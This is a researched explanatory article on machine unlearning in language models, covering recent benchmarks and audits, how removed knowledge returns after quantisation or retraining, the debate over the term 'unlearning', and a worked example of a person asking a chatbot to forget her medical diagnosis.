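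### Results in 2026

Researchers can now test methods with shared software such as *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which compared eight methods on ten measures. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) used that software to test eleven methods, several of them from 2025 and 2026, on TOFU and MUSE. It checked whether each method makes the model forget, preserves the model's other abilities, hides the removal, and gives the developer some evidence to show the person who asked for it. None of the eleven did all four. When removing 20 invented authors, only one method preserved enough of the model's other abilities, and that one leaked.

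The filter they add improves most of the scores. The original model drafts an answer, and the software compares how likely that draft is under the original and the edited model. If the draft is much less likely under the edited model, the software discards it and tries again. The filter is clever, but it keeps the original model in use, with the person's data still in it.

In a stricter audit that appeared in November, *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) trained small language models further on 1,000 documents, of which the models later had to forget 200. Before judging any removal method, they tried their test on a model retrained without the 200 documents. The test should have been unable to distinguish those documents from ones the model had never seen. It could not distinguish them when the documents were abstracts of scientific papers, but it easily did so when they were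 books. An auditor who skipped this check would have wrongly concluded that the model had not forgotten the books. The test had picked up differences between two collections of books, and using comparison books from the same source fixed the problem for the one model they tried.

On the valid test, the audit tested three families of methods, including gradient ascent with a retain set and NPO. Retraining passed every time, but no approximate method passed at any setting. Weak settings of gradient ascent changed the model too little, and strong ones broke it. Four of the seven strengths in one series looked like successful forgetting if the auditor checked only whether the documents had left a trace. But the models' perplexity on the documents they should have kept had risen at least 12-fold, and in one case about 50-million-fold. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words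 a model is choosing among. The models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and the three families are older than the best methods of 2026, so the audit does not rule out approximate unlearning in general, but it makes scores from studies without such a control hard to trust.

Forgetting methods seem to work better on larger models. Di Gennaro and colleagues tested two methods on models of increasing size from one family, and the larger models forgot about as well as the small ones while keeping more of their other abilities. This is encouraging for leading chatbots, which are far larger than any model in these studies.

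Repeated requests remain harder. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, found that a model of 8 billion weights declined rapidly after only 25 consecutive requests handled with gradient ascent. One cause is that requests overlap. "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" share most of their words, and each removal makes the model less likely to produce the shared words. Their method skips repeated text, chooses a gentler or harsher technique for each request, and changes only the layers that matter most to that request. It held up over as many as 300 requests, on models of up to 14 billion weights. At UK Biobank's rate of full withdrawals, 300 requests would take about three and a half years to arrive, but a chatbot that received 500 requests a month would reach that number in 18 days.

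A developer may also have deleted the original data before anyone asks to be forgotten. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, studied this case using face images. Before any request arrives, the developer stores a numerical summary of each person next to the model. When someone makes a request, the developer deletes that person's summary and briefly trains the model again using one new image of them and the retained data. This was up to 55 times faster than retraining, though the researchers do not guarantee that it removes everything. It also requires the developer to keep a sensitive profile of everyone, which partly defeats the purpose of deleting the data early.

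### Removed knowledge that comes back

The most serious evidence against approximate unlearning is that the knowledge can easily return. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. People do this routinely so that a model will run on a cheaper computer. Models edited with unlearning methods that protect their other abilities kept 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge on average, and this rose to 83 per cent when the weights were rounded to 4 bits.

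The likely reason is that four bits allow only 16 different values, so rounding can erase small edits. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart, training on Ana's pages left a weight at 0.42, and unlearning moved it to 0.44. Both numbers round to 0.4. An edit to 0.46 would round to 0.5 and survive, but larger edits do more damage to the model's other knowledge.

Further training can also bring knowledge back, but a test has to distinguish recovering a fact from learning it for the first time. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained edited models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. The models recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy they had before unlearning. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, recommends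 also giving the same amount of further training to a model never trained on the removed data. If the edited model picks up the knowledge faster, some of it was probably still there.

Methods from 2026 make forgetting more robust, mostly to rounding. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that looks for weights that can change slightly in any direction without bringing the knowledge back. In its tests, the forgetting largely survived 4-bit rounding. The method in *FIT to Forget* also resisted rounding and further training better than its rivals. But *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), which also proposes a more robust method, finds that 4-bit rounding generally weakens forgetting. The people who designed these methods measured the gains themselves, on small and medium models, and nobody has put the methods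 through an audit like Gulati and Wunder's.

How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. If the developer keeps them on its own servers, users cannot round them or train them further. If the developer publishes them, someone who rounds them so the model fits on a laptop may unknowingly undo the removal.

### What the word claims

Some researchers think the word "unlearning" promises more than most of these methods deliver. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists and lawyers, distinguishes removing data from suppressing outputs and argues that neither automatically satisfies a legal duty.

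Their best example of removal without suppression is an image generator called CommonCanvas. Its developers trained it only on openly licensed pictures, yet it can draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the pictures include people's holiday photographs from Disney theme parks. Similarly, a model retrained without Ana's records may still guess her illness from what it learned about similar patients. A filter suppresses data without removing them from the model, so it will probably not be enough if a law requires a developer to take them out.

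Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, go further and call the term "machine unlearning" overused. They would reserve it for claims that an edited model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely listed set of data. Methods that teach a model to refuse, scramble its representations or replace a fact should have other names. They criticize several later studies that used TOFU but counted wrong answers instead of comparing the edited model with one never trained on the data to be forgotten. A model that refuses every question about the forgotten authors would score very well that way, although a model never trained on them would guess.

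They also think that tests should cover skills as well as facts. For example, a company might train its model without permission on another firm's worked solutions to mathematics problems. If it then taught the model to refuse exactly those problems, the model would seem to have unlearned the solutions but would still be better at mathematics because of them.

Often people only want a model not to answer, and Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often enough when the goal is only to control what the model says. Arve Hjalmar Holmen wanted ChatGPT to stop calling him a murderer, and since the story was invented, suppression was probably the only remedy that could help him. European law has accepted something similar for search engines. Bogen and colleagues note that in 2019 the EU's highest court handled removal requests by having Google take links out of its European search results, without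 necessarily deleting the data behind them.

The reply is much weaker for the pacifist who does not want her essays in an army's model, and in cases where the developer has published the weights. Suppression might pass the European test for anonymity if it made extracting personal data very unlikely, even if the model did not resemble a retrained one. The experiments on rounding weights and further training suggest that most editing has not yet made extraction that unlikely.

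The dispute is partly about vocabulary, but a regulator who reads that a company has "unlearned" a person's data will reasonably think the data are gone. Yoon and colleagues would accept the broad use of the word if authors always qualified it and included the right test, which seems a fair compromise.

### Ana asks a chatbot to forget her

Suppose 20 web pages mention Ana, and some name her rare disease. A chatbot trained on those pages states her diagnosis to anyone who asks about her by name. She wants the chatbot to stop doing this and wants her data removed from the model. The developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers.

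| | Retraining without her pages | Editing the weights | Filtering the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Ana gets | The new model has learned nothing from any page the developer found | The chatbot will probably stop naming her disease, but traces may remain | The chatbot stops naming her disease if the filter recognises the question or the answer |
| What others lose | Months of computing, and whatever only those pages taught | Some ability, probably most on her disease and on similar names, and more with each new request | Possibly all answers about other people with her name |
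| What an outside auditor could check | The training records and the list of removed pages, but not whether the search missed one | Whether the edited model resembles a retrained one, if such a model exists | Whether test questions get past the filter, but nothing about the weights |

For the diagnosis, a filter is the fastest remedy and the easiest to undo if it blocks the wrong person. It would also be useful after retraining, because a chatbot with no information about Ana may still give her a false diagnosis. Editing could add some protection if a question gets past the filter. Only retraining clearly satisfies her wish to be out of the model, and the cheapest way to do that is to leave her pages out of the next model the developer was going to train anyway.

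If the developer says that it has edited the weights, an auditor who can only question the chatbot cannot confirm it. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) fooled checks of this kind on image classifiers about 97 per cent of the time without changing the models' internal representations. An auditor who could compare those representations before and after caught nearly all of the faked unlearning. Gulati and Wunder's audit requires the model from before and after the edit, Ana's pages, similar pages that the model never saw, and at least a few retrained models to show that the test works. That is realistic when a hospital has trained an existing model further on its own records. For a chatbot trained from scratch, the retrained models alone would cost as much as the retraining that the developer was trying to avoid.

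*TrustErase* (2026) instead proposes that an independent verification authority carry out the first training itself and later check whether the model in use reflects the requested removal. A hospital network might accept that, but a leading AI company seems unlikely to let an outsider train its chatbot.

An audit that uses both versions of the model creates a privacy risk. Gulati and Wunder could rank deleted records above retained ones almost perfectly by measuring how much worse the model had become at predicting each. They estimate that if one record in a hundred had been deleted, between 37 and 79 per cent of the records they flagged would be deleted ones. The auditor would therefore have to guard the old version, because anyone who obtained both versions and a list of names could make a fair guess at who had asked to be forgotten.
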